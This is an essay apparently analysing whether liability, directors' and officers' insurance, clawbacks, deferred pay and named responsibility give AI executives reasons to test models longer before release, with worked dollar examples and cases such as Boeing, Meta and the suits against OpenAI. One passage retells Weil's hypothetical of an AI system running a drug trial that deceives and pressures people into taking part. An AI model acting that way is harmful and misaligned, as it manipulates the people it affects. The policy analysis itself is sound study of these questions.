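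Meta's shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and ten other current and former leaders over the privacy failures that led to a $5 billion federal penalty. They also alleged that the board had overpaid the regulator to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. DLA Piper (2025) noted that this was the first *Caremark* case to reach trial. It settled on the second day, in July 2025, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The settlement was for $190 million, all from directors' and officers' insurance, according to *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) reported that the court had approved the settlement by April 2026.

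| | Boeing | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | $237.5 million | $190 million |
| Size of the loss | More than $20 billion in costs from the crashes | $7 billion to $8 billion in damages sought |
| Settlement as a share of the loss | About 1% | 2% to 3% |
| Paid by insurers | All of it | All of it |
| Paid by the directors | Nothing | Nothing |

Because the money went to Meta, Zuckerberg may have gained from the settlement as a shareholder. The plaintiffs' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of the settlement plus $4.8 million in expenses, which would leave Meta about $128 million. Someone who owned 13% of Meta, roughly his stake in 2019, would gain nearly $17 million, before subtracting the cost of defending the case and any increase in Meta's insurance premiums.

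The settlements also changed how the companies were run. Boeing agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep a safety ombudsman for at least five years. Meta agreed to toughen its privacy monitoring and make it harder to retaliate against staff who report privacy problems, according to Insurance Journal. Those changes could help a worried engineer be heard, even though no director paid for them. But both boards had denied or not admitted wrongdoing, and a director at another company would have learned that even a case a judge allows to proceed may cost its defendants nothing.

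### A different kind of insurance

When an insurer pays a company's liability costs, an executive benefits only through their shares. An executive who owns 0.01% of the company saves $1 for every $10,000 the insurer pays. Directors' and officers' insurance covers debts the executive owes personally, so it saves them $1 for every $1 the insurer pays.

Suppose the executive in the running example would certainly owe $20 million personally after an accident. The extra month of testing cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so it saves the executive $200,000 on average, plus $10,000 on their shares. Their part of the cost of delay is $85,000, so they should want to wait. If directors' and officers' insurance pays the whole $20 million, waiting saves them only the $10,000 on their shares, so they should want to launch. If insurance instead covered half of the company's liability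 and none of the executive's, the benefit of waiting would fall only from $210,000 to $205,000.

The argument that insurance hardly matters to this executive may hold for insurance of the company's liability, but directors' and officers' insurance changes the decision and is one of the reasons premise 3 holds. Its effect depends on how likely the executive was to pay personally in the first place. At the 4.9% rate in Correia and Klausner's settlements, an uninsured executive would have to expect a bill of about $153 million, rather than $7.5 million, before waiting became worthwhile. Neither an insurer nor the company can serve a prison sentence for an executive.

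An insurer could replace the lost incentive by charging careless boards more or supervising them. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the industry to find out whether insurers do this. According to Insurance Journal's *Should D&O insurers have a loss prevention role?* (2007), D&O insurers neither provided nor required help in preventing losses, although insurers of buildings and workplaces often do. *Failed Governance* (2018) summarises Baker and Griffith's 2010 book, *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*, as similarly finding that these insurers don't monitor directors and officers or charge premiums that vary with risk.

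Baker and Griffith argue in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* that insurers fail to supervise managers partly because managers choose the policy for their own protection and shareholders pay for it. An insurer that offered supervision would have to sell it to the managers it would supervise.

Miazad (2024), in *D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors*, argued that D&O insurers have begun to monitor how boards handle climate risk, because climate change threatens the insurance industry itself. An AI accident that led to claims against many boards at once might give insurers a similar reason to monitor AI safety, but they would still have to judge safety work that outsiders can barely see.

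### Lawsuits that name Sam Altman

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Altman on June 1, 2026, under its consumer protection law and for creating a public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". It alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment himself, and chose which features went into production. These allegations matter because the state needs to show that he took part in the conduct, but they are very general and not yet proven.

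The case went to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Rohrer (2026) reported in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* that Florida asked the court later that month to restrain OpenAI's development of new models. The attorney general had also widened an earlier investigation of the company to consider criminal charges.

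Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23 over claims that ChatGPT was safe. It wants up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). At the maximum, 750 violations would cost $7.5 million. Insurance policies often exclude civil penalties, so a state might be more likely than shareholders usually are to make an executive pay with his own money, unless the company could lawfully pay for him.

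Smalley called it unusual to name Altman, and politics may partly explain the choice. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was in a close race for the US Senate and that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI developer, was helping to fund his campaign. Executives who think prosecutors choose defendants on political grounds have less reason to expect that careful testing will keep them out of court.

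Both states' cases are mainly about what OpenAI told consumers. The suits closest to the release decision, which California and a group of nonprofits filed in November, name only organisations as defendants. Platkin and colleagues asked only for court orders, which a company can obey without anyone proving which executive was at fault.

Senators from both parties have proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI when someone misuses it, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Because the makers are companies, criminal liability wouldn't necessarily put their executives at risk. For example, nobody went to prison after PG&E pleaded guilty to manslaughter. To make executives liable, a bill would have to say which people are responsible and what they must have known or done.

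### An investor's case for personal liability

Giorgos Tsetis co-founded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argued that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger the public while risking nothing themselves. He pointed out that executives who misstate revenue to investors can be personally liable, and thought AI leaders should be too if they knowingly release a dangerous system, ignore their safety teams' warnings, underfund those teams, or hide problems. He didn't want to punish every failure, and he left open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

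His main evidence is his own experience. He wrote that a safety checklist showed him what to test, but personal liability made him worry about what wasn't on the list. It also made him insist on hearing about problems early and be more willing to delay.

Tsetis's investments give him a reason to oppose liability, which makes his support for it more credible. But he also thinks liability would help AI companies win customers' trust, and that would make his shares more valuable. He wouldn't face the liability himself unless he ran one of these companies. His experience is weak evidence because it comes from one successful company, and he can't know how careful he would have been without the threat of liability.

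The comparison with supplements is still useful because they fall under the same federal statute as Park's warehouse. Under Park's rule, an executive could be guilty of a violation without knowing about it. Tsetis credits that rule with keeping him awake at night, but his proposal for AI is narrower. It mostly concerns leaders who know about a danger or ignore a warning.

### Objections

Personal liability can make people too cautious. The executive who would certainly owe $20 million, with no insurance, should accept a month's delay that costs the company up to $2.1 billion, even though it reduces the company's expected liability by only $100 million. Some of that caution would be welcome if the accident would do far more harm than the company could pay for, but delaying a safe and useful product out of fear of a lawsuit would be wasteful.

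Personal liability may also lead good managers to refuse the job. Black and colleagues noted that fear of liability had long been a leading reason for people to turn down board seats, even though the real risk was tiny. In a companion paper, they defended keeping outside directors' personal liability close to zero. At an AI developer, the people who worry most about accidents might be the first to leave, and people who think the danger is exaggerated might replace them. This objection is weaker for founders, because leaving would mean giving up a company they control.

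A third problem is that people may write less down. If liability depends on what a leader knew, a memo about odd test results becomes evidence against whoever receives it. Tsetis expects leaders to demand bad news early, but they could just as well make it clear that staff should keep such news in the laboratory or report it by telephone. Leaders are most likely to do this under a rule that punishes only proven knowledge. Under Park's rule, prosecutors don't need to prove knowledge, so an executive would gain much less from staying uninformed. Oversight duties also encourage records, because a board with no minutes about safety looks as if it never discussed it.

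Blame may also fall on junior staff, who are closest to the evidence. Prosecutors charged two men from the rig after Deepwater Horizon and a test pilot after the 737 MAX crashes, but not the people who set budgets and deadlines. If one of the twenty dropped tests would have caught the fault in a model, a court could easily identify the engineer who skipped it. It would be much harder to prove that she skipped it because of the launch date, and an insurance policy written for directors and officers might not cover her.

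## Clawbacks, deferred pay and named responsibility

A failure can cost executives money even if nobody sues them. Most of their income comes from the company, which can take some of it back or delay paying it for several years. Regulators can also require a company to record in advance which executive is responsible for each part of the business.

### Taking pay back

A clawback is a rule or contract under which a person must return pay already received. The most important American example is Rule 10D-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022. If a listed company has to correct a significant error in its accounts, it must recover any bonus from the previous three years that its executives would not have earned on the correct figures. Suppose a finance chief received $10 million for meeting a profit target, but would have received only $6 million on the corrected profit.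 The company must recover the extra $4 million, even if the finance chief did nothing wrong.

The rule also bars the company from indemnifying the executive or paying for insurance against the loss, though executives can buy such insurance with their own money. These limits are much stricter than the law on oversight lawsuits, where insurers paid all of the Boeing and Meta settlements.

But a safety failure doesn't trigger the rule. If a developer skips four weeks of testing and its model causes a $10 billion accident two years later, the profits it reported in between were real, so there is nothing to correct. The rule also covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, not stock that vests simply because the employee stays. Anthropic has had to comply since it listed in November, while OpenAI is still private.

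Clawbacks for false accounts may encourage companies to neglect safety. Lilian Chan and three other accounting researchers reported in 2015 that managers at American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks manipulated their accounts less. These managers instead raised that year's profit by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending. Optional safety testing is another cost that a manager can cut without falsifying anything.

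The Justice Department tried a broader approach in a three-year pilot that began in March 2023. Companies that settled criminal cases had to make compliance a factor in pay and bonuses. If a company recovered pay from those responsible for the misconduct, it could keep the money and also subtract the same amount from its fine. In the best-known cases, the amounts were small. Albemarle, a chemicals company that settled a bribery case, withheld $763,453 in bonuses, less than 1% of its $98 million criminal penalty. The software company SAP withheld $109,141, about 0.1% of its penalty, and had to defend the withholding in court. Both companies held back bonuses they hadn't yet paid, which is much easier than recovering money an employee may already have spent. The pilot was due to end in March 2026.

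### Pay that arrives years later

An employee earns deferred pay now but receives it years later. If the pay is in shares, deferral stops the employee from selling them before an accident becomes known. But the employee still bears a share of the cost of delaying a launch. In the running example, where the extra month costs the company $850 million, a shareholder who can't sell should still want to launch.

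Debt-like pay is a fixed sum that the company owes the employee later, such as a pension, and the employee may lose it if the company fails. Launching early doesn't make the sum larger, so the employee has less reason to take risks. The table shows how an accident at an uninsured developer worth $850 billion would affect $7.5 million of an employee's pay, depending on the form of the pay.

| Form of the $7.5 million | Loss from a $10 billion accident | What the extra month saves on average |
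|---|---|---|
| Cash paid at once | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shares the employee can't sell | $88,000 | $880, but the delay costs $7,500 |
| Cash paid later unless the company fails | Nothing, because the company survives | Nothing |
| Cash paid later unless there is a serious accident | $7.5 million | $75,000 |

Only the last arrangement gives the employee a strong reason to wait. An employee who also owns 0.01% of the company would otherwise gain $75,000 by launching, and this arrangement exactly cancels that gain. That $75,000 is about 9% of the value of the employee's shares. A founder who owns 10% of the company would also need about 9% of the value of their shares at risk, or $7.5 billion. Insuring the company against liability doesn't change what either would forfeit.

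The pay also has to stay deferred until the harm comes to light. If an accident is equally likely to surface at any time in the ten years after a launch, a four-year deferral covers only 40% of the risk, and the employee would need $18.75 million at stake instead of $7.5 million. In October 2025 British regulators cut the deferral period for senior bankers' bonuses from eight years to four. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), financial firms had complained that the deferral rules made it harder to recruit abroad.

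Some evidence from banking suggests that debt-like pay makes executives more careful. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found in 2015 that banks whose chief executives held more debt-like pay relative to their shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better during the financial crisis. But cautious banks may have preferred to pay this way. A bank can also fail after losing a small part of its assets, which puts its executives' pensions at risk, while a $10 billion accident would take only 1.2% of the developer's value.

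Companies can adjust to deferral rules too. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, a 2022 paper by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, models a bank that must defer a manager's bonus. A moderate delay can make the manager more careful about risk, but a very long one has the opposite effect. Managers value distant pay less, so good incentives become more expensive and the bank provides weaker ones.

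### Fines paid in shares

In *No Soul to Damn*, Coffee proposed another way to reach managers. A convicted company would pay its fine by issuing new shares to a fund for crime victims. Existing shareholders, including managers, would then own a smaller fraction of the company. The fine could be much larger than the company's bank balance because it wouldn't be paid in cash. Fewer workers would lose their jobs because the company would keep the cash it needs for wages.

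In the running example, a penalty has to reach $85 billion before waiting becomes worthwhile. Few companies could pay that in cash, but a developer worth $850 billion could give the fund a tenth of its shares. An employee who owns 0.01% of the company would then lose $8.5 million. Ordinary liability insurance wouldn't restore the lost ownership.

Coffee also expected a large block of shares held by outsiders to attract a hostile takeover, which managers fear because they could lose their jobs. Managers at Anthropic would have no reason to fear one, because the founders' special share outvotes all the others. Former employees who had already sold their shares in a tender offer would lose nothing.

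### Putting a name to each responsibility

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and covered most regulated financial firms by 2021. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what they are in charge of. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, a regulator can penalise the manager for not taking the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but the burden of proof is now on the regulator.

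The statement makes it much easier to establish who was responsible. In an investigation like the one at General Motors, the regulator could start with a document that named the person in charge of recalls. That person could still defend themselves by showing they asked sensible questions and received false answers.

Regulators have fined few people for failing to take reasonable steps. The case closest to an AI release concerned the British bank TSB, which moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many customers couldn't get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not properly checked a supplier's assurances that it was ready before relying on them.

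Abarca's fine was worth about $100,000, one six-hundredth of the bank's. Cutting the chance of such a fine by one percentage point would be worth $1,000 to the employee in the running example. The damage to a manager's career probably matters more. Regulators can limit a manager's approval to a set period or attach conditions to it, but HM Treasury notes that they seldom do, partly because the formal notice this requires carries a stigma. A finding of failure presumably harms a manager's reputation far more than such a notice does.

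Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules forbid firms from paying a fine the FCA has imposed on an employee or director. The rules also forbid insurance against FCA fines, though insurance can still cover the cost of a legal defence.

Official evaluations suggest that the regime changes behaviour despite the small number of cases. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This evidence is weak because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey had no comparison group. There is no reliable estimate of how many failures the regime has prevented.

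### Britain reduces the paperwork

The British government consulted on reforming the regime in July 2025 and received 58 responses, many from financial firms and their trade associations. Most respondents supported removing the certification rules from legislation. These rules cover staff who rank below senior managers but could still cause significant harm, and require firms to certify every year that each of them is suitable. Several respondents told HM Treasury that the certificate had become a formality.

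The first changes took effect in April 2026, and regulators proposed more in October. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the changes would cut firms' annual compliance costs by an estimated 53%, or £229.9 million. Firms would still have to check that staff who no longer needed certification were suitable. For some senior appointments, they would only have to notify the regulator, not get approval first. The FCA conceded that it might have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that the change could let in "bad apples".

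The government also plans to repeal the detailed legislation on statements of responsibilities, so that regulators can set their own requirements. Firms had objected to updating the statements whenever someone covered for a colleague or a reporting line changed. The reforms would remove much of this paperwork, but senior managers would keep their personal duty to take reasonable steps, which is the main threat to them.

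Several firms said that the regime deters candidates from abroad, particularly from the United States, which supports the objection that personal liability drives away good managers. But these firms wanted lighter rules, and their comments don't show whether the people who stayed away were more or less careful than those who took the jobs.

### What an AI developer could copy

Naming a responsible manager could matter a great deal at an AI developer. If a statement of responsibilities made blame certain instead of unlikely, the manager with $5 million in future earnings to lose would accept a delay costing up to $600 million, rather than $125 million, without any change in the company's liability. The manager would still reject the extra month, which costs $850 million.

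Britain can enforce its regime because financial firms need permission to operate and regulators can keep unsuitable people out of senior posts, but American AI developers don't need a licence to train a model. A regulator would also have to decide which steps were reasonable, and nobody has settled whether those include, for example, four more weeks of testing.

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee at each company would receive the reports and oversee the work.

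The accord assigns oversight to a committee, so it doesn't make any one director or executive responsible for a failure. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but signing doesn't make them personally liable. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would choose someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Tsetis welcomed the accord but thought voluntary promises weren't enough.

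The committee could make directors more vulnerable to oversight lawsuits, because a director who has received an auditor's warning about a problem can't easily claim ignorance of it. But having the committee also makes it harder to accuse the board of having no process for safety.

The events before the Hugging Face attack show why a named executive might help. According to Duball's summary of a New York Times report, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, company emails showed executives asking for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. If one executive had been formally responsible for containing the tests, staff would have known whom to warn, and that executive would have had a strong reason to refuse to speed up testing. The accord would make such a refusal easier only if the executive could take it to the board committee.

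### Microsoft's security bonus and the problem of measurement

Microsoft, which builds AI models and sells OpenAI's, has tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security since 2024. It did so after a government review blamed its avoidable mistakes for a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers read American officials' emails. Microsoft said a third of the individual performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on their cybersecurity work. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to cut his 2024 cash bonus, which fell by about half to $5.2 million. His total pay that year still rose 63%, to $79.1 million, mostly in stock.

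It's hard to tell whether tying bonuses to security has improved it. Hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software in 2025, but one attack doesn't show what would have happened without the bonuses. The scheme covers cybersecurity, not whether an AI model is safe to release.

A developer that wanted to reward safe releases would have to decide what to measure. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a job has several parts, rewarding the part an employer can measure may draw effort away from the rest. Transocean's focus on injury rates before the Deepwater Horizon disaster is an example of this risk.

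Suppose a team has eight weeks to test a model. Each week spent on a standard list of tests cuts the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points, and each week spent looking for unexpected problems cuts it by 0.2. If the team spends four weeks on each, it cuts the chance by 1.2 points. If a bonus for the score on the standard list leads the team to move three weeks from the open-ended search to the list, the reduction is only 0.9 points, even though the score improves. The team would have to work three more weeks on the list to make up the difference.

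Microsoft partly avoids this problem because its board assesses each leader's security work instead of relying on a single score. An AI developer's board could likewise reward an executive for giving the team time to investigate odd results, whether or not they turned out to matter. The directors would need to understand the tests well enough to tell a serious investigation from one that merely took a long time, and to hear about the results from someone other than the executive whose bonus they were deciding.

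## How much insurance matters beside the other losses

The effect of liability insurance on how carefully people test AI models could be small in two senses. It could be a small fraction of liability's effect on a person, or it could be small compared with that person's other reasons for being careful or not. Insurance can't save an executive's career or slow down a rival, but this supports one of these claims much more strongly than the other.

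### In proportion and in absolute terms

In the model of one person's choice, someone who owns a fraction s of the company loses s(1 − k)L in an accident, plus the career penalty R, where L is the liability and k is the insured share. If an insurer pays half of a $10 billion liability and ignores testing, a founder with 10% of the company loses $500 million instead of $1 billion, and an employee with 0.01% loses $500,000 instead of $1 million. Insurance therefore cuts the liability part of everyone's incentive by the same proportion, k, whatever their stake.

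In absolute terms, insurance saves a person s × k × L, which may be small beside everything else they stand to lose. The fraction it removes from their whole incentive is

skL / (sL + R)

With no career penalty, the share of the incentive that insurance removes is k, or 50% for the employee. If an accident would also cost the employee $5 million in future earnings, that share falls to 8%. Moral motives lower it in the same way, so if the employee would pay another $4 million to avoid having helped to hurt people, it falls to 5%.

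De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional, such as an architect, who can use an AI system's advice and pay to check it. A harmful mistake damages the architect's reputation whether the architect or the AI developer is legally liable, and nobody else can take over that loss. The architect may therefore be reluctant to use the AI even when the developer is liable, which fits the view that shifting liability matters less than it seems.

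But the architect may also stop checking. Suppose, using invented figures, that a check costs $20,000 and makes a $1 million accident five percentage points less likely. An accident would also do $200,000 of damage to the architect's reputation. By checking, a liable architect avoids an average loss of $60,000. If the developer pays for the harm, the check saves the architect only $10,000 on average, so the architect skips it. Reputational damage can replace liability as a reason to check only if the damage would be large enough.

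### The running example with real cover

The $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly arranged would pay 3% of a $10 billion liability. If the premium doesn't depend on testing, this cover reduces the 0.01% shareholder's benefit from the extra month from $10,000 to $9,700. The $300 difference is small compared with the $85,000 that the delay costs the same person.

Other things weaken the effect of liability far more than insurance does. If the employee expects to sell 60% of their shares before an accident becomes known, the month is worth $6,000 less to them, which is twenty times the reduction from insurance. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the month would be worth $5,000 less.

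For the very worst accidents, the main problem is that the company can't pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes being judgment-proof as moral hazard under another name, because victims bear the costs that the company escapes. A $300 million insurance policy wouldn't further weaken the company's incentive to prevent such an accident, since its shareholders would lose everything with or without it.

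The table varies the assumptions for an employee with a 0.01% stake in the company. In every case, the month of testing cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and the insurer ignores the testing.

| Loss | Cover | Career penalty | Month saves, uninsured | Month saves, insured | Delay costs the employee | Does cover change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $300 million | None | $10,000 | $9,700 | $85,000 | No, launch |
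| $10 billion | $5 billion | None | $10,000 | $5,000 | $85,000 | No, launch |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | None | $10,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 million | $60,000 | $55,000 | $6,000 | No, wait |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | $7.8 million | $88,000 | $83,000 | $85,000 | Yes |
| $400 million | $300 million | None | $400 | $100 | $200 | Yes |

In the fifth row, the career penalty accounts for nearly 90% of the reason to wait and insurance removes less than 6% of it, but insurance still changes the choice because the decision was so close. In the last row, the sums are trivial for this employee. But a founder with 10% of the company faces the same choice with $400,000, $100,000 and $200,000 at stake, and insurance changes that decision too.

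With $300 million of cover and no career penalty, insurance changes the choice only if the delay costs the company between $97 million and $100 million. If the employee also has $5 million in earnings at stake, the range rises to $597–600 million but is still $3 million wide. As long as the loss exceeds the cover and the company can pay the rest, the width equals the cover multiplied by the drop in the chance of an accident, whatever the employee's stake or career penalty.

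If a delay were equally likely to cost any amount from nothing to $1 billion, this policy would have a 0.3% chance of changing the decision whether to delay. A $5 billion policy would raise that chance to 5%. So insurance matters little at the largest developers mainly because the cover is small compared with the cost of a delay.

### A small developer

Suppose a developer worth $500 million has a $100 million insurance policy, and its model causes $150 million of harm. The insurer pays two thirds. Without the policy, the developer would lose 30% of its value, compared with about 1.2% for the $10 billion accident at a developer worth $850 billion. With the policy, it loses 10%, so a founder who owns a fifth of the company loses $10 million instead of $30 million.

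If a month of testing cuts the chance of this accident from 2% to 1%, it saves the company an average of $1.5 million without insurance, but only $500,000 with it. A delay that costs 0.1% of the company's value, the same fraction as in the running example, costs $500,000. An uninsured founder is clearly better off financially by waiting. An insured founder breaks even either way, and is better off launching if the delay costs even slightly more.

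An attentive insurer could restore the incentive by charging a fair premium, which would be $2 million without the extra month and $1 million with it. Both figures are within the 0.3% to 3% of the limit that Trout gives as typical for policies covering technology companies' professional mistakes. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. This founder's policy is around that size, so the insurer might examine it closely, but a developer with $20 million of cover would probably get only a questionnaire.

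The founder may also be wrong about what the policy covers. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) warned insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked their policies for AI exclusions. A founder who wrongly believes an insurer would pay two thirds has as little reason to test as one who is covered, and the victims may go unpaid.

### Routine claims and larger policies

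The argument is also weak for frequent, moderate claims. Suppose a developer faces 20 claims a year of $5 million each and pays the first $1 million of every claim. Insurers then pay $80 million of the $100 million total. Better monitoring would cost $10 million a year and prevent a quarter of the claims. It would save an uninsured developer $25 million but an insured one only $5 million, so the insured developer wouldn't pay for it. Anyone is unlikely to lose their job over one of twenty such claims, so the career penalty can't replace the incentive that insurance removes.

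Frequent claims give an insurer plenty of data to justify raising premiums, but insurers don't always act on it. Trout cites research finding that insurance sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse or reduced it only slightly. The same research found that insurance tended to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, where a single claim could be large enough to make an insurer look for risks in advance.

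A law could also make insurance matter more at the largest developers. Trout compares a mandate for about $100 million of cover with one for $2 billion or more. For a $10 billion accident, a $2 billion policy raises the insured share, k, from 1% to 20%. For a $2 billion accident, it raises k from 5% to 100%. The developer would then pay none of the liability itself, so liability could deter it only through the premium or the insurer's conditions.

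Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of this cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A developer whose testing persuaded the insurer to charge the lowest rate instead of the highest would save $80 million a year, although the extra month prevents only $20 million of insured losses on average. The saving is nearly as much as the $100 million that full, uninsured liability is worth in the running example, but far less than the $850 million cost of delay. Trout also doubts that ordinary insurers would offer much more than $500 million of cover without government pressure.

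### When an insurer refuses

An insurer has more influence over a release when it can refuse cover. Suppose it won't cover a new model until the team finishes the extra month of testing, and the developer would lose $2 billion in contracts with businesses that require cover if it launched without any. The month costs $850 million, so the developer waits. The employee with a 0.01% stake would lose $200,000 almost at once from an uninsured launch, compared with the $10,000 that a distant and unlikely lawsuit contributes to the decision. A sales manager with no shares would also care, because the lost contracts would count against this year's target.

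An insurer can delay a model by refusing to cover it, even without billions at stake. It loses only the premium from the delay, so it refuses whenever it expects claims to exceed that premium. For the same reason, it may be too cautious and hold up a safe model that it doesn't understand.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes that developers be allowed to deploy potentially dangerous systems only if they have liability insurance that increases with the system's capabilities, or enough spare capital to insure themselves. Insurers could then block a deployment by refusing cover, but a developer with as much cash as Anthropic might well qualify to insure itself. Trout's proposal to ban developers from using their own captive insurers would remove that option. Without such a law, refusals will mostly affect small developers, which need the cover more and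 have fewer ways to do without it.

### Weil's case for stronger liability

Van der Merwe and colleagues saw liability as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil replied that it should be the main tool, because the basic problem is that developers create risks for other people and don't pay for them. Under strict liability, a developer would also gain from finding new safety methods, whereas negligence only gives it a reason to adopt well-established ones.

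A catastrophe could still bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from working. Weil therefore wants courts to charge for the risk of catastrophe after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and pressures people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

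For a shareholder with a 0.01% stake, the punitive damages raise the loss from $1,000 to $201,000. They could also almost eliminate insurance dilution. If the law bars insurers from covering punitive damages, an insurer that pays the full $10 million of compensation covers only 0.5% of the total. This bar would also create a problem for compulsory insurance, because an insurer that can't cover punitive damages has no reason to include them in the premium.

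Even this might not make the extra month in the running example worth its cost. A 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe would add $2 billion to the $10 billion liability, so the month would save $120 million. The court would have to find a risk of 7.5% for the savings to match the $850 million cost of the delay.

Weil admits that current law is a serious obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and judges dislike awards that are many times the compensation. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation. It is also hard to estimate the risk of something that didn't happen, though regulators have to make a similar estimate earlier and with less information. The plan also fails if smaller accidents rarely happen before a catastrophe, or if the cheapest way to prevent them leaves the risk of catastrophe in place.

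Weil's argument mostly treats a developer as a single decision-maker that responds to expected costs. In *The Limits of Liability*, Weil (2024) drops that assumption for governments, whose officials care more about political incentives than economic ones, and concludes that liability would be a weak tool if the state took over the leading developers. Similarly, an engineer at a private company who owns no shares in it may care as little as an official does about what her employer has to pay.

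Pass-through also affects whether stronger liability is worth its costs. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argued that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. If little of the liability reaches the people who choose how long to test, it may add little safety.

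### What the alternatives assume

Politicians disagree about how much new law AI liability needs. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and few precedents settle how careful a developer has to be. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill to make suing developers easier.

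Friedman proposes that if an accident cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other frontier developers would cover the rest, with the riskier ones paying more. This would give developers a reason to monitor each other and share safety tools. It would work only if executives cared that their company might have to pay for another developer's accident, and it is already unclear how much they care about their company paying for its own.

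Supporters of compulsory insurance rely more on annual costs than on lawsuits. Dattani argued that existing liability won't be enough because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers write, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a compulsory government scheme for risks too large for any insurer. Developers would pay fees based on their risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers, using a method that rewards honest answers. Both proposals work only if costs respond to testing and managers care about their budgets.

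Direct regulation can work even if pass-through is zero, because a developer barred from releasing a model has to stop, whoever owns its shares. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department block a model, but only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Fines, however, reach people in the same way as any other company cost. New York's maximum fine for a first violation would cost the employee with a 0.01% stake $100. Weil objects that regulators know less than developers and are better at enforcing known precautions than at getting companies to look for new ones.

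| Policy | What it assumes about pass-through | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger company liability | Executives respond to large losses the company may face years later | Developers test no longer when their expected liability rises |
| Liability shared with rivals | Executives also respond to losses from other companies' accidents | Developers pay their share but never monitor each other |
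| Compulsory insurance | Premiums or refusals respond to testing, and managers respond to them | Premiums follow revenue, and insurers never refuse a release |
| Orders that block a release | Nothing, if the developer obeys | Regulators can't tell good testing from bad |
| Penalties for individuals | Company losses don't reach the right people, but personal ones would | Employers or insurers pay, or the blame falls on junior staff |

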